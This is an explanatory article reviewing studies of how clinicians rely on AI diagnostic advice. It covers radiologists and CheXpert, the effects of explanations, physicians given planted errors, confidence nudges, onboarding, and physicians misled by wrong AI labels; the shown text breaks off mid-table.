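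The form of the advice may also affect how much weight radiologists give it. CheXpert gave probabilities, which a radiologist can use to adjust their own estimate partway, while the wrong mammogram suggestions that misled even experienced radiologists were categories, which a reader must accept or reject. According to RSNA, a study of 220 physicians reading chest X-rays found that they may rely too much on an AI that points to a specific area of the image.

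### Giving each case to the AI or to a radiologist

If radiologists combine the AI's evidence badly with their own, a hospital could avoid asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a rule used CheXpert's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. They assumed the AI was free and a radiologist cost $10 a case.

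The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI, CheXpert, depends on the cost of missing a finding. For airspace opacity, if a miss costs less than $100, CheXpert should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely expensive, radiologists should decide 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists should decide the cases where CheXpert's predictions are uncertain, because seeing those predictions made them perform worse. CheXpert should decide the cases where its predictions are confident, since it did better alone on those than radiologists did with its help. Dividing cases this way reduces errors and saves $4.90 a case compared with radiologists working alone.

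Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's authors, made a broader argument with the cardiologist Eric Topol in a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes him on the problem: "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." They propose three arrangements:

- **AI first:** the AI prepares the clinical background from the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the image.
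- **Doctor first:** the radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could combine these arrangements, for example by letting an AI clear normal screening images and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist. Rajpurkar and Topol want a certification process for the AI systems and pilot programmes to test the arrangements in real clinics.

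Separating the roles prevents a radiologist from giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but it does not remove the AI's errors. When the AI decides alone, the hospital accepts all its errors, including those a radiologist would have caught. In the AI-first arrangement, a summary that leaves out a patient's cough could mislead a radiologist who has no reason to suspect the omission.

The calculation by Agarwal and colleagues also covers one finding at a time, while a patient's X-ray may show several. CheXpert beat 69% of radiologists on airspace opacity, but only 43% on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist would still have to check many of the X-rays the AI had cleared of opacity for other findings, which would reduce the savings. The researchers add that radiologists might behave differently once they knew they were getting the harder cases under a rule.

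Others object to any AI working alone. In Radiology Today, Kottler argues that patients do not want AI to provide their care autonomously, and that hospitals should improve collaboration instead. *Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 perspective article, makes a similar case for AI "teammates". It cites a Stanford study in which a system built from the best individual AI agents was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% for another arrangement. This result is a warning about AI systems that work without people, but it does not show that clinicians and AI work well together.

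Better design might reduce double counting without separating the roles. Huang and colleagues suggest that an AI could combine all the test results into one answer and hide the separate results, so that physicians cannot count any of them twice. But physicians would find that answer harder to check. Alternatively, the AI could report only information that the physician does not already have.

Agarwal and colleagues say their proposal holds only if radiologists keep making these mistakes. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, the best rule would give them the AI's prediction in many more cases. The experiment could not show whether radiologists learn this with long use. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, reports that radiologists in one hospital system rejected 30% of an AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. A fall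 like that could come from better judgement or from greater deference.

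## Medical students given explanations with the AI's diagnosis

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw CheXpert's probability for each finding but no reasons for it. If an AI also names the features of the case that support its answer, a clinician can check them and might notice when the reasoning is poor. Regulators hope for this too, and Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output.

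Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested the idea on 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student worked through 15 written cases, giving 3,855 decisions in total. The task was to pick the right medication from five options, though the paper calls these decisions diagnostic. Students divided 100 percentage points among the options, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the students to receive a paragraph of medical reasoning with the advice. GPT-4o answered 73.4% of the question bank correctly, while the students, without help, averaged 61.7% on ten questions from the same bank.

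| AI's advice | Probability on the right option, no explanation | Probability on the right option, with explanation | Implied AI accuracy, no explanation | Implied AI accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Khanna and colleagues measure accuracy as the probability a student finally put on the right option. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. Even without an explanation, students given wrong advice put only 14.3% on the right option, less than the 20% it would have received from an even split. This may be partly because the questions GPT-4o got wrong were also hard for students.

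### The net gain at different error rates

If e is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the average effect of adding explanations is:

Net gain = 6.3 × (1 − e) − 4.9 × e = 6.3 − 11.2e points

At the experiment's error rate of 27%, the gain from explanations is 3.3 points. It would be 5.2 points at an error rate of 10%, 1.8 at 40%, and zero at about 56%. On these numbers, explanations would help with almost any AI worth consulting.

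The calculation assumes that the two effects stay the same at every error rate, but the experiment measured them at only one. It also gives equal weight to points gained and points lost. If losses after wrong advice count double, because a wrong drug does more harm than a right one does good, the gain at a 27% error rate falls to about 2 points, and there is no gain at a 39% error rate.

Explanations also made students more confident in their final answers, and this effect was slightly larger when the advice was wrong. Khanna and colleagues worry that a doctor who feels certain of a wrong answer is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

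### What the students' answers imply they believed

The last two columns of the table estimate how accurate the students took the AI to be. Khanna and colleagues did not ask for this figure. They worked backwards from how far each student moved, using Bayes' rule. If the AI is right with probability μ, and its errors fall equally on the four other options, a student should update like this:

posterior odds = prior odds × 4μ ÷ (1 − μ)

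Suppose a student gives option B a 30% chance and the AI then recommends B. If she believes the AI is right 73% of the time, she should move to 82%. If she moves to 85% instead, she has acted as though its accuracy were 77%. (The paper uses the same example but puts the answer at about 85%, which its own formula does not give.)

After correct advice with an explanation, students behaved as if the AI were 88.2% accurate, 15.2 points above its true accuracy of 73%. Without explanations the gap was 10.9 points, so explanations added 4.3 points. After wrong advice, explanations added 3.4 points.

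This is a measurement of the students' mental model of the AI, but it depends on several assumptions:

- **Students follow Bayes' rule exactly.** Anyone who rounds a final estimate up from 97% to 100% counts as believing that the AI is infallible.
- **The AI's errors are spread evenly.** A language model that errs will more often pick a tempting wrong option, so its advice deserves less weight when it names one.
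- **Students move only because they trust the AI.** An explanation may also remind a student of a treatment guideline, and she then moves because she knows the answer.
- **Students should have believed 73%.** The instructions said only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so a student who assumed 80% had not misread them.

The third assumption matters most because it affects the comparison between students with and without explanations. Some of the 4.3 points may come from medical learning rather than misplaced trust. Learning is a less likely reason for the rise after wrong advice, because there the explanation supported the wrong drug.

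The estimates also suggest that students had some sense of when the AI was wrong, and that explanations barely changed this while raising their trust in all the advice. Students treated right advice as about 8 points more reliable than wrong advice without explanations, and about 9 points more reliable with them. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because explanations increased students' movement toward the advice more when it was wrong than when it was right. But students who already agreed with right advice had little room to move toward it.

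### Which students lost most

Khanna and colleagues split the students' initial answers by accuracy and confidence. Explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students who were accurate but unsure, whom the paper calls "humble experts". After wrong advice, these students put 22.4% on the right option without an explanation and 10.0% with one. Explanations of right advice gained them only 3.6 points, so they lost 0.7 points overall, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small gain. Students who were inaccurate but confident gained the most overall, 9.9 points. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a student who would have put 9% on the right option without an explanation cannot lose 12 points.

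The loss was even larger when the student's first choice was right and the AI was wrong, which are the cases relevant to strict over-reliance. In those cases, students ended up putting 35.7% on the right option without an explanation and 21.3% with one. When the student's first choice was wrong and the AI was right, an explanation raised the final figure for the right option from 74.6% to 88.4%.

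Khanna and colleagues propose giving explanations only to less accurate clinicians, and estimate that this would produce a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for explaining to everyone. But the 4.7 points appear to be the average gain among those who receive explanations. If the more accurate half receive none, the average gain across all clinicians is only about 2.4 points, so by the paper's own figures it would be better to explain to everyone.

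### Lay people, medical students and physicians

The largest comparison of people with different levels of training is a study of skin disease that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the study, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*.

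In the first part, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 skin marks were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or harmless moles. The AI was right about ten. Participants saw its prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI, similar images with the same label, or text written by a language model. The table shows how each changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

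| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, and in every row the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. The explanations seem only to have made people defer more, since one that helped them catch errors would have increased the gain without increasing the loss. As in Wuhan, text still helped on average, because the AI was right five times out of six.

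In the second part, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in each of 12 images, with no list of options. Wrong advice changed their accuracy by about 2 points at most, whatever the explanation. Columbia DBMI calls their expertise a "firewall". Xu and colleagues found that the AI's prediction alone helped physicians most and adding a text explanation helped least, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

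However, the physicians' accuracy could not fall much. Without the AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another did not lower their score. The lay people started at about 70% on an easier question, so the contrast between the two groups is weak evidence of which one defers more.

Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). This is better evidence that training helps, but the label also covers people who do not know the answer. Someone who has an 11.5% chance of being right on each case, and who sees two or three cases with wrong advice, has about a three in four chance of getting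 them all wrong even if she ignores the AI.

Physicians were also less resistant when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. With written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher in this order. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

### Whether a wrong answer comes with a worse explanation

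Explanations can expose errors only if those for wrong answers look different from those for right ones and the clinician notices the difference. Khanna and colleagues assume there is no difference on average, because a language model can write equally fluent reasons for either. If they are right, a convincing explanation is no evidence that the answer is correct, and readers are mistaken to become more confident because it reads well.

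The skin study made such a difference especially unlikely. One model chose the diagnosis, and the researchers then asked a second, GPT-4V, only to explain it. When the first model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape, colour and border as signs of melanoma. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Even when one model supplies both the answer and the reasons, the reasons may not reflect how it reached the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiment of its own, therefore argues that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons.

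Clinicians may be misled even when an explanation shows signs of the AI's bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models. One rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps showed this bias by highlighting features outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

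Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The 2.3-point difference (figures are rounded) has a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps may have helped a little, but they did not restore the clinicians' accuracy. To notice the bias from a heatmap, a clinician had to know what heatmaps show and realise that highlighted bones meant the model was estimating age.

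In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested the argument most directly. They showed 85 doctors and medical students chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was. The explanations were generally less correct when the advice was wrong, so participants could have noticed a difference.

When the AI's advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with only a text explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. A relatively correct text explanation made them about 10 points more likely to agree with wrong advice than no explanation did. They still liked text best, and thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

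When the AI gave good explanations for right answers and poor ones for wrong answers, participants were 7.1 points more accurate with text and heatmaps together than with text alone. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people can combine text and heatmaps to judge whether the AI is right. For instance, a heatmap over the wrong part of the lung could contradict a plausible sentence. But when the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the advice, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly.

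Explanations designed around what specialists look for may do better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with such explanations than with the AI's predictions alone, and the gain was unrelated to their experience. An earlier study of a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that explanations raised clinicians' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Higher average accuracy does not by itself mean that dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors, since the students in Wuhan were also more accurate on average with explanations but resisted wrong advice less.

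## Physicians trained in AI use who still followed wrong advice

Explanations didn't reliably help clinicians catch an AI's errors, so a hospital might rely on training instead. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested how physicians who had already taken a course in AI responded to wrong advice. They ran the trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and reported it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and then in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026.

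All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use conventional reference sources and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 language model. Half, chosen at random, received its unmodified suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases.

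### From 14 points to 28

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Under the scoring rules in the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025), participants earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each, choosing a top diagnosis and proposing next steps. Physicians who received unmodified suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those whose suggestions included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint.

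That average covers all six cases, but the two groups received different advice on only three of them:

Average gap = ½ × gap on altered cases + ½ × gap on unaltered cases

If the groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was 28 points, or 23 using the unadjusted scores. But physicians who noticed a planted error may have started to doubt the good suggestions too, and lost points on those cases. Part of the overall 14-point gap would then come from the unaltered cases, and the gap on the altered ones would be smaller than 28 points.

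A physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis could still earn points for sensible next steps, so the overall score only partly reflects such mistakes. Accuracy on the top diagnosis alone was 90.5% with unmodified suggestions and 76.1% with planted errors. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points, or about 37 points on the altered cases under the same assumption.

According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The planted errors cannot have misled the others. If the 28-point gap came entirely from the physicians who consulted ChatGPT, the average gap among them was about 40 points on the altered cases.

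### What the trial could not measure

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not measure the course's effect. Untrained physicians might have lost 40 points on the altered cases, which would mean the training helped a good deal, or they might have lost the same 28. To find out, researchers would have to give both kinds of suggestions to trained and untrained physicians and compare how many points each group lost.

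The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did better or worse than they would have alone. Like the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, it can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the effect of not getting correct advice.

Physicians given wrong advice also lose the help of right advice, and another trial in Pakistan suggests that this loss could be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training completed up to six vignettes, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If ChatGPT had helped as much in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, losing its right advice would explain nearly all of the 28-point difference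 there, even if the errors misled nobody. But the two trials are not closely comparable, since physicians with unmodified advice scored 84.9% in the Qazi trial and 71.4% in this one. Qazi and colleagues' conclusion that the errors induced automation bias is plausible, but their design cannot establish how much automation bias there was.

The trial with the 27.5-point difference doesn't show the value of training either, because both groups were trained and differed only in access to the model. Its abstract nonetheless says the result underscores the "critical need for AI education". The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even with training they missed much of its advantage.

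A general course might do little to help physicians catch planted errors, because it can teach them that language models make mistakes but not which of six suggestions contains one. The researchers in this trial chose where to put the errors, so the errors followed no pattern that a user could have learned. A physician could catch one only by knowing the medicine or by checking the suggestion against another source.

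General training could still make physicians more cautious about all AI advice, right or wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI affected how readily they accepted its recommendations in 10 of 11 studies. A course that only lowered trust would lead physicians to follow less wrong advice but also to reject more correct advice, so whether patients benefited would depend on how often the AI was right.

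### Consultations with the AI's suggestion shown or hidden

Unlike the Pakistani trial, the Spanish study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included an unaided group. In the study, 13 family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The physicians had a 30-minute introduction to the software, not a course in AI. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The physicians worked without it in the other 120.

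The researchers chose difficult cases, and the AI made its own mistakes. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Cusacovich and colleagues also recorded what the AI would have suggested in consultations where physicians could not see its suggestions, which shows how often physicians reach the AI's wrong diagnosis on their own. The percentages for right suggestions below are calculated from the paper's counts.

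| AI's leading suggestion | Physician's first diagnosis agreed, suggestion hidden | Physician's first diagnosis agreed, suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |

Physicians who never saw the wrong suggestion still agreed with it 40% of the time. Some of that agreement is unsurprising because the AI had only the patient's answers to the physician's questions, so if the physician forgot to ask about a symptom, both lacked that information. Counting all agreement with wrong advice as over-reliance would give a rate of 57% here, though most of those physicians might have made the same mistake without the advice.

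Seeing the AI's suggestion raised the physicians' agreement with it by about 17 points when it was wrong and 18 points when it was right. These increases were similar, so there was no sign that the physicians could tell good suggestions from bad ones. The increase for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant (17.0 points after adjustment, 95% CI −2.7 to 36.8).

The paper's counts also allow a rough estimate of the harm. Physicians' first diagnosis was right in 61 consultations without the AI and 79 with it. Subtracting the cases where their diagnosis agreed with a right suggestion leaves 14 and 6, which should be the cases where the physician was right and the AI wrong. By this estimate, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians were right in 30% of cases if it was hidden and 12% if it was shown. The estimate assumes that the judges always counted a right diagnosis as agreement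 when the AI was also right.

Overall, the AI still helped. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. For the first diagnosis, the figures were 57.0% and 47.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison somewhat favours the AI because physicians in both conditions could not consult the outside sources available in a real clinic. Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, is among the paper's listed affiliations.

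Cusacovich and colleagues report that the AI raised accuracy by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter. These figures are hard to trust because the researchers defined a case as hard if physicians without the AI had got it wrong, and each case had only about three consultations without the AI. Regression to the mean would therefore produce the same pattern even if the AI helped equally on every case. The paper treats these comparisons as exploratory.

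### A traffic light beside each suggestion

General training had not taught physicians which suggestions to doubt, so the Pakistani researchers next gave them a signal for each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. For every participant, three of the six suggestions contained planted errors. According to the trial's listing on DecenTrialz, participants needed at least ten hours of training on language models, including practice in evaluating the models' output.

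One group saw the suggestions alone. The other also received what the researchers call a nudge. These physicians first saw how accurately ChatGPT answers standard medical test questions, then saw a numerical rating and a coloured light beside each suggestion, with red for low confidence. The rating was the average of those given by three language models from other families.

The group with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the benefit came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 15 points on each. Some of it could also have come from the unaltered cases, where a green light may have encouraged physicians to accept correct advice. The trial listing gave a planned enrollment of 50, but 72 people took part. Enlarging a trial is harmless if researchers decide to do it before seeing any results, but otherwise it makes a chance finding more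 likely.

Every physician in the nudge group received both the accuracy figure and the light, so it is unclear which one helped. The accuracy figure may have done nothing, or even harm. ChatGPT's suggestions were wrong on half of the cases in the trial, so a benchmark score well above 50% would have encouraged physicians to trust it too much. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, cite earlier research in which an AI's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but the effect faded quickly once they had watched the AI work. Two more groups, each given only one of the two parts, would have separated the effects.

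Calling the light a "nudge" also leaves out that it gives physicians new medical information. A red light means that three other models disagree with ChatGPT. Physicians could have improved by following the light without thinking any harder about the patient. The result therefore supports giving physicians a second opinion, but it is weaker evidence that a prompt to be careful changes how they reason.

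The light probably looked more effective than it would in a clinic because the errors were planted. The researchers altered ChatGPT's answer after it was generated, so nothing would have led the other three models to make the same mistake. When ChatGPT's own answer is wrong, because a case is misleading or the published evidence is poor, the other models may well agree with it and the light would be green.

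In practice, fewer than half of an AI's suggestions are also likely to be wrong, so a larger share of red lights would be false alarms. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones. If half of all suggestions are wrong, as in the trial, 90% of red lights mark a real error. If only 5% are wrong, about 32% of red lights do. A physician who checked after each red light and found nothing wrong two times out of three might soon stop checking.

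### Telling people where one system fails

A different approach is to teach users where the particular system they are using goes wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) calls this information a behaviour description, meaning a statement of how the AI performs on a recognisable group of cases, for example that it is right about only 20% of them. Unlike an explanation, which gives reasons for one answer, a behaviour description gives the AI's track record on similar cases.

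Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers, none of whom were recruited as clinicians, had to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. For each task, about 25 people worked alone, 25 with an AI, and 25 with the AI and descriptions of its weaknesses. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only three of the ten items from two groups where it did badly. Workers in the third condition saw a description whenever one of those ten items appeared.

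The descriptions helped most clearly with woodpeckers. The AI often confused red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, and workers who saw only its predictions did worse on these birds than people with no AI. Workers who also saw the description avoided this decline. On the satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate on their own and noticed the AI's errors without a warning, so the descriptions made no significant difference.

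On the hotel reviews, descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews they concerned. The AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so workers could have been right about 80% of them by always choosing the other of the two possible answers. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that workers did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, and the descriptions did not help them judge one.

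The same problem could arise in medicine. Warning a family doctor that an AI is unreliable on rare rashes may not help if the doctor can't identify the rash either, although it could prompt a referral. Such a warning is useful to someone who can check the AI's answer, such as a radiologist who is told that the AI often misses hairline fractures and can see one by looking again.

Overall accuracy with the descriptions was significantly higher than without any AI for the reviews and the birds, but not significantly higher than with the AI alone. The study therefore shows that descriptions can prevent a specific error, but gives weaker evidence that they improve decisions overall. Cabrera and colleagues add that professionals might notice failures more often than the workers in the study did, or pay less attention to the descriptions.

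### Learning from selected failures

People may remember an AI's weaknesses better if they have been caught out by them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag built a short course on that idea for people answering questions about Wikipedia passages. Their algorithm picked nine practice questions that together covered the AI's strengths and weaknesses. For each one, the learner went through four steps:

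1. Answer the question or hand it to the AI.
2. See the right answer, the AI's answer and which of the two choices was better.
3. Look at two contrasting examples and a list of typical words, to see how far the lesson extends.
4. Write a rule, such as "the AI is bad at questions about football".

The researchers tested the course on 50 Mechanical Turk workers, with 100 more in two comparison groups. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so the line between them was about as clear as it could be. Still, only 25 of the 50 wrote the right lessons. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was good only at musicians.

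Workers with the right lessons scored 62.8 on the test, compared with 53.5 for those with wrong ones. This may be partly because careful workers are more likely both to find the rule and to answer well. The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, barely above the untaught group's 57.6, but only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The teaching made people better at choosing which questions to answer themselves, but they also handed the AI more questions that it got wrong.

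Half of the learners failed to find the rule themselves, so later researchers taught it in words. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected data on when people relied on an AI and how well they did without it. An algorithm searched these data for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in plain English, and the researchers taught these descriptions to new users before they started work, a step called onboarding.

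Onboarding was tested on two non-medical tasks. It raised accuracy by 5.2% when people had to find traffic lights in blurry images with an AI's help, but had no effect when people answered multiple-choice exam questions. Showing people a recommendation on each exam question about whether to use the AI, without any onboarding, made them less accurate. Such recommendations can therefore reduce accuracy, which is another reason for caution about the traffic light in the Pakistani trial.

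### Onboarding for clinicians

Only one of these teaching experiments tested clinicians. *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested therapists who assess how well people move after a stroke. The patient raises a cup to the mouth, and the therapist judges how far the arm moves and whether the patient compensates, for instance by leaning sideways. An AI trained on videos of 15 stroke survivors judged the same two things. It scored 82% for range of motion and 77% for compensation on a standard measure that balances false alarms against misses.

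The researchers first interviewed ten therapists about what they would want to know about a new AI. The therapists preferred examples of similar patients to lists of important features, because they wanted to check quickly whether the AI was right about such patients. The finished system therefore showed the five most similar recordings in the AI's training data by default. For each recording, therapists could see the patient, how the AI had performed and how much human therapists had agreed about it.

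Sixteen therapists then assessed patients both with these examples and with only the features behind the AI's prediction. With the examples, they made a higher proportion of right decisions and a lower proportion of wrong ones. This is encouraging because the AI and its errors were real and the users were professionals. But the study was small, and the system chose recordings that resembled the patient under review, so the examples may have helped therapists judge that patient directly as well as learn when to trust the AI.

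Other clinicians might need only a short briefing. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a simulated intensive care unit stopped unsafe AI recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop every unsafe one. A bedside nurse who spoke up for the technology persuaded a minority of physicians to follow an unsafe recommendation. The researchers suggest that a short briefing on the system's benefits, limits and legal position could have prevented this, but they did not test one.

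A hospital that introduces such training could test whether it works by recording users' decisions. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) proposes treating onboarding as a course with measurable results, in which users practise on selected AI failures and receive a card listing when to trust the AI and when to double-check. The hospital would then measure how often users change a right answer to a wrong one, and how much more readily they accept right advice than wrong. It would repeat the test later, on new cases and after updates, to see whether the skill lasts. Lee reports no trial of this framework. By its standard, the evidence of readiness would be how well users handle a set of wrong suggestions before and after a 20-hour course, rather than their attendance.

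## Physicians whose patients' outcomes contradicted the AI

Even without a course, clinicians might learn about an AI's errors by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. An AI labelled fictitious patients as more or less likely to benefit from a new drug. The labels were wrong, and the physicians saw each patient's outcome immediately after deciding whether to treat. On average, they still rated the drug as more effective for the patients labelled more likely to benefit.

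### Sixty patients with a wrong label

The first experiment had 105 physicians with 13 years' experience on average, and the second had 118 with 11 years. Both groups imagined treating a rare, invented disease with a drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, in random order. The AI had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to the drug and 30 "lowly sensitive". The physicians knew nothing else about the patients, or about how the AI worked or how accurate it was.

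Physicians chose whether to give each patient the drug, then saw on screen whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

| Experiment and AI label | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
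| 1, high sensitivity | 70% | 20% | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, low sensitivity | 70% | 20% | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, high sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, low sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the drug raised every patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, but physicians gave it to far fewer of the patients wrongly labeled low-sensitivity. As a result, about five fewer of those 30 patients recovered than in the other group.

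The drug had no effect in the second experiment, yet the ratings were only two to four points lower than in the first. The two experiments used different but similar groups of physicians, so the ratings seem to have depended very little on whether the drug worked.

Physicians in the first experiment also rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither their ratings nor their general attitudes to AI significantly predicted how many patients they treated.

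### Recovery with the drug minus recovery without it

Many patients recover without treatment, so the number who recover after taking a drug does not show whether it works. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, give the standard measure:

Effectiveness = P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without the drug)

Suppose a physician gives a drug to 20 patients and 14 (70%) recover. She leaves ten others untreated. If two of those ten (20%) recover, the drug's effectiveness is 70 − 20 = 50 percentage points. If seven (70%) recover, it is 70 − 70 = 0. The treated patients' results are the same in both cases, so she needs the untreated patients' results to tell whether the drug works.

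Psychologists call seeing an effect where there is none an illusion of causality. Matute and colleagues report that the illusion is stronger when recovery is common and when people use the treatment often, because both produce many cases in which a patient takes the treatment and gets better. People tend to give these cases too much weight.

The physicians may have done the same. Their average ratings for the high-sensitivity group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. A physician would answer 70 if she ignored the untreated patients or took "effective" to mean that most treated patients get better. Neither possibility explains the lower ratings for the other group, where 70% of treated patients also recovered.

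The rating scale also inflated the error in the second experiment. The correct answer was 0, the lowest possible rating, so any mistake or uncertainty could only raise the average. In *Reducing the causal illusion* (2025), the same researchers note that ratings are lower on scales that run from −100 to 100. This problem affects both groups of patients, so it is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between them.

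### How a wrong label protects itself

The next table shows what a physician who treated patients at the average rate would have seen, calculated from the treatment and recovery rates above. Each row covers 30 patients.

| Experiment and AI label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
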